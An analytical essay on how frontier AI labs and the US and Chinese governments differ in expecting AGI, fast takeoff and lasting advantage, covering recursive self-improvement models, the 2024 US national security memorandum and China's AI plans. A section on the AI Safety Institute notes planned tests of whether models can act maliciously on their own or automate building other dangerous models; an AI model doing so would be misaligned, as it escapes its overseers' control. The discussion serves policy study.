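# How frontier AI labs and their governments differ over AI takeoff in the United States and China

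## What labs and governments can disagree about

A few companies and institutes in the United States and China, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general AI models. Many of their leaders predict they will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Some expect superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all such tasks, soon after. Officials in both countries have mostly spoken of AI as an industry to lead, a tool to spread through the economy and a source of national strength. A country's belief gap is the difference between what its labs and its government expect.

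Belief in an AI "takeoff" combines several beliefs that people hold separately, and officials in the same government can disagree about them. A common summary, that labs believe in a takeoff and governments do not, is therefore too coarse to test.

| Name | Country | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | Maker of ChatGPT; Sam Altman leads it |
| Anthropic | US | Maker of Claude; Dario Amodei leads it |
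| Google DeepMind | US | Google's AI lab, maker of Gemini; Demis Hassabis leads it |
| Meta, SpaceXAI | US | Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies, which also train large models |
| DeepSeek | China | Lab that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; Liang Wenfeng leads it |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Moonshot AI, MiniMax | China | Start-ups that train their own general models |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent | China | Internet companies with large AI labs of their own |
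| Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab | China | State-backed research institutes |
| White House | US | The president and advisers, who set AI policy, often by executive order |
| Commerce Department | US | Controls exports of advanced chips |
| Congress | US | Passes laws and budgets |
| Politburo | China | The Communist Party's committee of top leaders, under Xi Jinping |
| State Council | China | The cabinet, under Premier Li Qiang; it issued the national AI plan of 2017 |
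| National Development and Reform Commission | China | The economic planning agency |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | China | Runs industrial policy, including some AI funding |
| Cyberspace Administration | China | Regulates online content and licenses public chatbots |

### Timeline, takeoff and lasting advantage

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. Takeoff is the growth of AI capability from about human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or a few years, and a slow one takes decades. Lasting advantage is the idea that whoever gets there first stays ahead.

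Timelines depend heavily on what counts as AGI, so two people can predict different years for it even if they expect AI capabilities to advance at the same pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a demanding definition, requiring performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities.

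MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate why the speed of takeoff would matter to a government. They imagine the technological and political history of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Human deliberation and official schedules would not speed up with the technology.

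American labs often treat the three ideas as steps in one argument. As Qian describes it in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, automated AI research is decisive, so whoever starts it first wins. But each step could be wrong even if the others are right.

Someone can be confident that a takeoff will happen without expecting it soon. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for takeoff in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, which had 35 years left.

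Others expect AGI but slower progress afterwards. According to Qian, many Chinese researchers think self-improvement requires robots acting in the physical world, which takes longer than rewriting software.

Someone can also expect AGI soon and a fast takeoff, yet doubt that the leader will keep its lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the finished model. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that whether the leader keeps its lead depends on what drives the takeoff. If better software alone is enough, power would by default gather in one company or country. If AI also has to improve chips and build the factories that make them, the gains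 would spread across many countries and industries.

Officials can describe AI as a race without having a view on when AGI will arrive or how quickly change will follow. When the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, warned of an "AI arms race", the phrase implied rivalry but no particular date or speed. An official can believe that the first mover wins in AI, just as in batteries or telecoms, without expecting AGI at all.

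### Recursive self-improvement in numbers

Most forecasts of a fast takeoff assume recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the term only for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote that "we are not there yet" and that reaching this point is not inevitable, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for.

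AI can speed up research without causing a fast takeoff, which requires each gain to raise the pace again. If AI triples the speed of research and the speed then stays constant, three years produce nine years of progress at the old rate. If research instead runs at three times the old speed in the first year, six times in the second and twelve times in the third, those three years produce 21 years of progress.

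Whether gains feed on themselves like this depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains a toy model of the contest. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because the easy ideas have gone:

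- If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. Progress fizzles.
- If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Added together, all the doublings that could ever happen fit inside eight months.

Progress can't become infinite in eight months, since some physical limit would stop it first. The important point is the dividing line, which is a factor of two because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce.

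Forethought expresses the same condition with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Someone who rejects the explosion can still expect very rapid progress for a year. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and AI software improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

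The evidence on r somewhat favours acceleration but is inconclusive. The research group Epoch's central estimates of r were 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. These estimates use the number of human researchers as a crude measure of research effort. Sceptics also point out that AI researchers would need computing power for their experiments, and that training each new model can take months. Forethought accepts that both would slow progress but thinks there are plausible ways around them.

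A measurement to compare with the model has been available since November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for about 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's rate of progress at about twice that of a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that METR guessed AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning.

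Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If only software speeds up, it has to progress perhaps two to three times faster to double the overall pace. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Ideas also run out faster at the higher pace, so Cotra guesses that a speed-up of about ten times is now needed. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

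AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the doubled pace, and has to grow faster to raise it. A single observed doubling is consistent with both a steady faster pace and the start of continuing acceleration. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

### Adoption framing

Officials who pass over all this usually use an adoption framing, which treats AI mainly as a technology whose value comes from its spread through the economy and the state. *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure* (Ding, 2022) examined Chinese policy as the promotion of a "general purpose technology", the economists' term for inventions such as electricity whose benefits grow as more industries adopt them.

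People who emphasize AI adoption may also believe in AGI, because a view about where AI's value lies leaves open what machines will be able to do. Some do doubt AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the technology company Huawei, contrasts China's practical use of AI with an American pursuit of AGI. Wu of Alibaba holds both views. In the argument quoted by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, AGI is Alibaba's ultimate goal because wages make up half of the world's output, so AI able to do most human work would create the world's largest industry. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI is already a top priority of the Party's technology planners, who pursue it together with adoption.

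A focus on adoption is harder to reconcile with expecting a fast takeoff. Officials who expected AI to outpace every institution within two years would be unlikely to prioritize putting chatbots into factories during that time. So a government's enthusiasm for adoption is very weak evidence about its timeline and somewhat stronger evidence about its view of takeoff.

### How to infer a belief

The obvious evidence of what a lab or government believes is what it says it expects, but the speaker may have something to gain by saying it. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, set out a path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. Zhu Song-Chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks most people use the term "AGI" to raise money, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*.

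Statements deserve more weight when the speaker would face consequences for a false one. In its 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Securities law punishes misleading claims in such a filing, which makes it better evidence than a podcast. Public statements can also understate a company's progress. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

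An actor's revealed beliefs are the expectations implied by its spending, its rules and the risks it takes. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate on this evidence between a "Believer" that China was racing to AGI and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic pointed to a funding round in which China's industry ministry listed AGI as a focus. The projects aimed at data centres with 1,024 specialised chips (GPUs), while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Regulators also made the search company Baidu wait months for a licence to release its chatbot. Both the small scale of the projects and the licensing delay suggest that Chinese officials did not expect AGI within a few years.

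Constraints on a country's AI development can look like disbelief in AI takeoff. The Believer answered that American export controls had cut China off from the best chips. The Skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, whereas a country that really believed in takeoff would have concentrated them. This is a good reply, but it shows only that nobody able to concentrate the chips had chosen to.

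A lab's conduct can also wrongly suggest that it expects a takeoff. In February 2026, MiniMax claimed that AI wrote 80% of its new code, without mentioning recursive self-improvement. Qian concludes that Western analysts should not mistake silence about AGI for inactivity. But automated coding saves money whatever a lab believes about AGI, so it is weak evidence that MiniMax expects a takeoff.

Labs and governments can also differ in their second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what another actor believes. In December 2025, Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI earlier that year, said "thank god" that the PRC did not seem convinced of AGI at the time. Such a belief affects how much urgency Americans feel, whether or not it is correct. Second-order beliefs also make statements harder to interpret. When Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not engage in "unrestrained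 international competition", ChinaTalk's Skeptic took him at face value, while the Believer thought he was trying not to alarm Washington.

The same difficulty arises within the American industry. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei asked AI companies to slow down, during the same weeks that METR was measuring Anthropic's acceleration. Either insincerity or a belief that rivals will not stop would explain this.

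### Officials who differ

It is often misleading to write that "the government believes" something, because official statements, scientific advisers and military publications can emphasise different things. Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. According to the headline of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for a strong orientation toward applications. Toner, in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the session, observed that the official summary mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. But Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the session, has a developed view of AGI. According to Qian, Zheng expects it not only to process data but also to sense its surroundings, including people, and adjust its behaviour to them. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published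 in the newspaper of China's armed forces, discusses how human-level AI would affect war.

People who work for the same party-state need not agree. The phrase "the government believes" is most reliable when it rests on a decision that someone had the authority to make, such as a budget or a rule, and least reliable when it rests on the general tone of speeches. Claims about what a lab believes need some of the same caution. Geopolitechs notes that company statements about AGI often reflect one person's view, because the company has no shared definition of the term.

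### A Chinese term with two meanings

Chinese official documents are also hard to interpret because the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI handles many tasks, as any modern chatbot does, but the term doesn't imply that it matches a person. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English translations in use and chooses "general artificial intelligence" for the Politburo's 2023 call to develop the technology. The South China Morning Post translated the same sentence with "artificial general intelligence", which makes the Politburo sound far more ambitious.

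William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think the ambiguity is overblown. They told Kuo, who interviewed them for *The Diplomat*, that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that English speakers call AGI. In the thousands of Chinese AI documents their team has studied, authors use the two terms interchangeably and often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese one.

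That is strong evidence of how the field uses the term, but weaker evidence of what a committee of politicians meant by it. A couple of months after the 2023 meeting, an article in the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained the term by contrasting it with "specialized AI", which suggests the modest meaning. The *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, defined it by "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which falls between the two meanings.

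The surrounding words are usually the best guide to whether 通用人工智能 means AGI or general-purpose AI. The five-year plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths to 通用人工智能 and separately for promoting general-purpose large models (通用大模型). If the first phrase meant only general-purpose AI, the drafters would have had little reason to list the two separately. Qian therefore reads it as AGI in the plan, but accepts the more modest meaning for 2017. In an online discussion titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter preferred "general-purpose artificial intelligence" for the 2026 text too, and another noted that the subject takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

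## American labs and the 2024 national security memorandum

In the autumn of 2024 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each published an essay on what AI would soon become, and on 24 October President Biden signed the first US strategy on AI and national security. All three texts appeared within five weeks, so they show what the labs and the government expected at about the same time. The two essays make different claims, so agreeing with one would not have meant agreeing with the other.

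### What Altman and Amodei forecast

Sam Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website on 23 September. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, quoted the essay: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". Altman conceded that it might take longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*. Two thousand days from the essay's publication is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and four thousand is September 2035. This was a loose timeline for superintelligence, not AGI, and Altman called it possible rather than likely.

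Altman based this view on the record of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quoted him as saying that it "works, and we will solve the remaining problems". He expected AI to keep improving as companies trained it on a larger scale.

Altman committed himself to less on takeoff, but his dates rule out a slow one. AI in 2024 still fell short of people at many tasks, so if superintelligence arrived on his schedule, the whole takeoff would have to fit into the same few thousand days. He came closest to addressing lasting advantage when he warned about scarcity. Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* summarized his warning that without enough energy and chips, AI would be a limited resource that countries might fight wars over and that mainly served the rich. This argument for building more data centres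 holds whether or not the first builder stays ahead.

Dario Amodei's essay followed in October and is far more specific. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, avoided the term AGI, which he found imprecise, and described "powerful AI" instead. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks on a task, using a computer as a remote employee would. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and then he set the question of timing aside. (In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he thought it might arrive within one to two years, so his earliest date had slipped by about a year.)

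Most of the essay concerns what happens after powerful AI exists. Amodei rejected both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add little. He borrowed the economic concept of the marginal return to a factor of production and applied it to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from more intelligence. He guessed that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Powerful AI might make such discoveries ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He was very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

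Amodei mentioned recursive self-improvement only in a footnote. He thought AI would probably help to create more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit it. He still expected AI itself to "continue to get smarter quickly". He therefore predicted a takeoff in AI capability, with slower but still radical change in the wider world.

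Amodei also proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organization RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Even a temporary lead would bring military superiority. The coalition could then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that stopped competing with it, and might turn its lead into a "durable advantage". On this account, the first mover stays ahead only if governments make the lead last, and Amodei thought they would need close cooperation from companies to do it.

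### Forecast or insurance

The memorandum Biden signed in October 2024 has two obvious readings. Officials may have accepted the labs' forecast and begun to prepare for it, or they may have thought it merely possible and prepared as a precaution.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether officials expected AGI or were only guarding against the possibility, because a precaution can be worthwhile even when the event is unlikely. For example, a testing programme that cost $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if AGI arrived would be worth the money at any probability above 1%. A cheap measure therefore shows only that officials did not dismiss the forecast. An expensive or binding measure that would be wasted if AI stopped improving would be much stronger evidence that they believed it. Some measures may also have had nothing to do with AGI, since a government that sees AI as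 an ordinary but important technology still wants its agencies to use it well.

Biden had ordered the memorandum in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and officials spent about a year on it, so neither essay can have prompted it. The labs could also make their case in person, since National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had by then spent four years meeting their chief executives and researchers.

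### How the memorandum describes AI

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on public benchmarks or similar tests. This definition is relative, so the best models of any year would qualify, however far they were from human level. The memorandum does not use the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence".

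The drafters acknowledged that nobody can predict technological change with certainty. They attributed recent advances to better algorithms, more efficient chips, growing industry investment and larger sets of training data, and wrote that these drivers "show little sign of abating". This is very close to Altman's argument from scale, but Altman named a date, while the drafters concluded only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

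The government accepted the labs' premise without endorsing their forecast. This favours the insurance reading only slightly, because a president would be unlikely to announce a date for AGI in a public document, even if everyone who worked on it had one in mind.

### Chips and energy

The memorandum said the United States must keep developing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced computing facilities to maintain its lead. It directed the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for data centres, clean power, transmission lines and fibre. It also made it a national security priority to let skilled foreign AI researchers enter and work in the country. The Georgetown CSET paper *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* linked the memorandum's emphasis on computing to its focus on frontier models, which need orders of magnitude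 more computing than earlier kinds of AI.

In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said the United States risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. A government that expected AI to plateau soon would not plan for that much power.

But private companies were paying for that bet. In December 2024 Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. His host, Gregory Allen, put the largest AI companies' planned spending on data centres and energy in 2025 at $300 billion. "Aren't you glad the government's not paying for it?" Buchanan replied, adding that electric vehicles and new factories would need the extra power anyway (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, transcript, 2024). The spending shows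 what the companies believed. The government contributed permits, which cost little and would have been useful whether or not the bet paid off.

The memorandum also supported the existing controls on exports of advanced chips. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that such controls, along with large investments in infrastructure, depend almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is near. This seems too strong, because the administration had restricted chip sales to China before ChatGPT existed, as Buchanan pointed out. Officials also did not want to supply rival armies and intelligence services, a reason that applies however capable AI is. The controls match a central part of Amodei's entente strategy, but someone can support them without sharing his forecast.

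### Espionage

The 2024 national security memorandum said that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain the results of American AI research. It introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make a model much cheaper to copy or use. The main example is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They contain everything the model has learned, so anyone who steals them has the model.

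The White House gave its staff and the intelligence agencies 90 days to recommend ways to better spot foreign threats to the AI industry. It gave the agencies 180 days to list the points in the supply chain that an enemy could most plausibly disrupt. The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or model weights. Sullivan said companies would receive more timely warnings about hacking and spying.

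This fits the first reading better than the chip provisions do. Theft of a lab's weights would matter more if models were about to start doing AI research, because the thief could put them to work as researchers. If AI were about to plateau, stolen weights would only save rivals some money, since they would soon catch up anyway. Still, the government offered help without demanding anything in return, and the memorandum sets no minimum security standard for labs. Officials who were confident that the weights would soon decide the balance of power would probably have demanded more.

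### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department had created the AI Safety Institute after Biden's 2023 order, and the memorandum gave it a formal charter. The institute became the labs' main contact in government and the body that would test their models before and after release. Within 180 days, it was to try to test at least two frontier models before their public release. It was also to write guidance on managing risks, choose methods for measuring abilities in science, mathematics and coding, and report to the president at least once a year. Other agencies would run classified tests, with the National Security Agency covering cyberattacks and the Energy Department covering nuclear and radiological risks.

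The memorandum comes closest to the labs' idea of takeoff in its list of what the institute should look for in those first models. Most of the list concerns misuse, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. But testers were also to check whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour by itself, and whether it could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

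Someone in government had evidently thought about AI that builds AI, but the memorandum's wording covers less than recursive self-improvement. It includes a model's ability to produce other dangerous models but omits its ability to speed up AI research as a whole.

A government insuring against a bad outcome would want this kind of testing, because it gives early warning. The testing was also voluntary, and the order to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". Binding tests would probably have needed a law, so their absence is better evidence of the limits on the president's powers than of what officials expected. Those limits explain the small scale less well, since a government convinced that AI would transform the world by 2026 or 2027 would have had reason to ask for tests of more than two models in six months.

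### Rivals' AI and the classified annex

The public text contains little about other countries' progress in AI. It never names China, but it warns that competitors had made AI a top priority and "may soon devote resources" that American developers could not match without government support. A classified annex covers rivals' use of AI. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), officials confirmed that adversary threats were the annex's main subject.

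If any part of the government's plan assumed a race to AGI, it could well be in the memorandum's classified annex. Outsiders who conclude from the public text that officials had no such race in mind are relying on the less sensitive part of the document.

### Use by agencies

Much of the rest of the memorandum concerns adoption inside the government. Agencies were to hire people who understood AI, share computing resources and simplify how they buy software, so that companies new to government work could compete. Each was to have a chief AI officer. A companion framework listed forbidden uses, such as removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons. Officials argued in the briefing that clear prohibitions would speed up adoption, because agencies that don't know what the law allows tend not to try anything.

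Sullivan warned that even with the best models, America could "lose because we didn't put it on the field". He thought a country with worse models could win by deploying them faster, which is plausible only if the gap between the models stays fairly small. Amodei, by contrast, thinks the coalition that leads in powerful AI can set the terms for everyone else. The provisions on agency use fit Sullivan's emphasis on adoption better than they fit the labs' forecast.

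Officials also seem not to have adjusted the memorandum's schedule for the possibility that a "country of geniuses" would arrive before April 2026, when guidance on the risks of computer-aided biology was due. Biden left office 88 days after he signed the memorandum. Only two of its dated tasks fell due before then, and both were to set up committees, one on procurement within 30 days and one to coordinate agencies within 45. The American Institute of Physics' science-policy news service observed that most of the work was left to the discretion of the next administration. Agencies were to file annual reports for at least five years. Governments normally schedule work this way, so the timetable proves little.

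### Sullivan on uncertainty

Sullivan presented the memorandum at the National Defense University on the day of its release and described the disagreement among experts more openly than the drafters had. Some of the people he consulted believed AI capabilities would grow exponentially, "building on themselves", possibly "well within this decade". Others thought progress had slowed or soon would, so applying existing systems would matter most for the foreseeable future.

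The first view combines a short timeline with a takeoff. Sullivan neither endorsed nor dismissed it. He called the uncertainty unprecedented and said his job was to be ready for "the entire spectrum of possibilities" in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond.

Sullivan, who presented the policy, gives the insurance reading himself. It also explains why the memorandum seems to prepare for two different outcomes. Power plants and the protection of weights are most valuable if AI growth is explosive, while procurement reform is most valuable if progress plateaus. Sullivan may have sounded more neutral than he was, since a national security adviser has little to gain from taking sides in a scientific dispute. But he gave explosive growth as much attention as a plateau in a speech to future commanders and intelligence officers, so whatever he privately thought, he was treating the labs' forecast as more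 than marketing.

### Buchanan before and after leaving office

Buchanan is the best evidence for the other reading. While still in government, he avoided the subject. When Allen asked at the December event about "wrestling openly with what might come of things like AGI", Buchanan answered that the memorandum was about general-purpose systems, "without getting into the AGI discussion". He ranked the technology with nuclear weapons and space flight, but said it differed from them in that the Defense Department had not paid for it. As a result, he said, officials understood frontier AI less well than they had understood the earlier technologies, and had "very little control" over what companies released.

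Three months later, as a private citizen, Buchanan discussed AGI with the journalist Ezra Klein in an episode the *New York Times* titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that Buchanan thought transformative AI would likely arrive before the end of the decade and had been trying to persuade policymakers to take this seriously. A Marketing AI Institute summary, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)*, gives his date as probably within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Marcus quotes Buchanan telling Klein that reaching AGI would bring "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities", and that the United States had to keep its lead.

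At least one senior official who worked on the memorandum, Buchanan, had come to roughly share the labs' timeline and to believe that leading in AI mattered a great deal. The episode's title is an overstatement, though, because Buchanan was only one adviser, speaking after he had left, and he may have grown more confident over the winter as AI kept advancing. If he needed to persuade policymakers, many of them presumably did not agree with him.

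The government's actions are therefore better described as insurance, even though some of the people who designed the policy expected to need it. In November 2024 a congressional commission called for a bolder option, a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI, and the public memorandum contains nothing close to that.

Near the end of the interview, Buchanan called for "intellectual humility" and said it was consistent to expect a transformative technology soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. Marcus took this as doubt about the timing. Klein wrote to him afterwards to suggest that Buchanan was mainly uncertain about what to do, and Marcus accepted that Klein might well be right. If he is, the memorandum's modest measures are weaker evidence than they seem that officials did not expect AGI. Officials who fully expected it but had no idea how to prepare might also have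 ordered a few tests, some faster permits and a series of annual reports.

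## Chinese labs and the Chinese government before 2025

Biden's officials were responding to labs that had already made forecasts, but in China the government moved first. The State Council issued its national AI plan in July 2017, before any of the start-ups whose founders made AGI their stated goal existed, including Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. However, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that large Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the plan.

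### The 2017 plan

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan has targets for three dates, shown here as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
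| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The 2030 goal concerns China's rank among countries, so China could reach it with AI far below human level if no other country had better AI. The 2017 plan measured success by the size of the industry and called for AI in factories, hospitals, farms, courts and the armed forces. It also called for building a "first-mover advantage", so the idea of a race was already present without AGI.

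A few passages are more ambitious. The drafters listed eight fields of basic theory to fund, including quantum computing and computing modelled on the brain. In another field, which combines human and machine intelligence, they hoped for learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but they set no separate date for this.

Analysts disagree about how much these passages matter. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) sees the plan as the start of a clear progression in which AGI went from an implicit objective to an explicit one. Heide observes that the plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems. The Carnegie Endowment thinks China's leaders at the time understood AI mainly through specific uses, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and industrial automation. These views are compatible, since an ambition can stay in a research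 plan for years without much funding. What the government funded is a better test of how much the passages matter.

### What the plan paid for

The drafters called their funding scheme "1+N", meaning one new megaproject for AI alone (the "1") plus AI work inside existing national programmes (the "N"). Spain's innovation agency, CDTI (2023), describes the aim as a single chain of support from basic research to commercial products.

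The megaproject opened in October 2018. In *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018), China's Ministry of Science and Technology invited proposals for 16 research tasks in theory, shared technologies, sensors and chips, with a budget of 870 million yuan. Later calls under the same title covered 22 tasks and 560 million yuan in 2020, 21 tasks and 534 million in 2021, and 16 tasks and 472 million in 2022. The four calls budgeted about 2.4 billion yuan (roughly $350 million) for 75 tasks, an average of less than $5 million per task. Actual spending may have been lower. In Xinhua's *China invests big in developing new generation AI-techs* (2020), a ministry official put the first two batches of projects at 1 billion yuan, compared with the 1.43 billion budgeted in the first two calls.

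The ministry's 2018 call let up to ten institutions share one project. By 2021, two of the four themes were applications, one for the economy and society and one for government administration. Applicants for most tasks under those two themes had to raise at least two yuan from other sources for each yuan from the state. For a farming advice platform and a system for diagnosing livestock diseases, they had to raise four.

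ChinaTalk's Skeptic describes the megaproject as a way to fund dozens of small research projects, and its funding calls support that description. A government that expected one kind of system to transform everything would be unlikely to divide its flagship fund this way. But the megaproject was only part of state support. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials also steered an existing network of state venture capital funds towards AI.

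This approach worked by the plan's standards. Chinese companies came to dominate the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, or even passed it. They lost that confidence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### One sentence from the Politburo

On 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo held its quarterly meeting on the economy. In one sentence of the official summary, the leadership asked officials to take the development of general AI (通用人工智能) seriously, create a good environment for innovation and take risk prevention seriously. It had never promoted general AI in a summary of this kind.

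The sentence gives no date, budget or definition. Its context suggests the leaders were thinking about economic growth. China's economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment would reach 21.3% in June 2023.

Some readers in China did take the term in its ambitious sense. In *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), written on the day of the meeting, the Chinese brokerage Zheshang Securities translated the term as "AGI" and said it meant machines that think like people and do many kinds of work. Yet its analysts seemed to expect little more from AGI than better-connected industry. They reasoned that industry would need such machines to link separate devices, producers and companies, and they recommended seven sectors to investors, including smart cars, smart household appliances and care for the elderly.

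After a major announcement, Party and state media usually explain what the leaders meant. The *People's Daily*, the Party's own newspaper, did this in the opinion article that contrasted general AI with "specialized AI" and referred directly to the Politburo meeting. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the writer considered even systems that can do several tasks to be in their "early stages". This suggests that the Politburo was not asking the country to prepare for human-level AI, though an opinion article can't settle what its two dozen members meant.

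The clause on risk is also ambiguous. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* linked it to AGI, described as a more powerful successor to current systems. Officials may simply have been worried about what chatbots might tell people. That same month, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and output, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars and companies, including Baidu, objected, and the final rules, issued in July, were milder. Regulators gave up some control to help Chinese companies catch up, which shows that they thought chatbots were important but is little evidence of whether they expected AGI.

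Other officials made grander claims. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, told a Beijing conference that summer that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", with large effects on labour and production, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. This is a strong claim about AI's economic importance, but it implies no particular speed, because the first industrial revolution took many decades.

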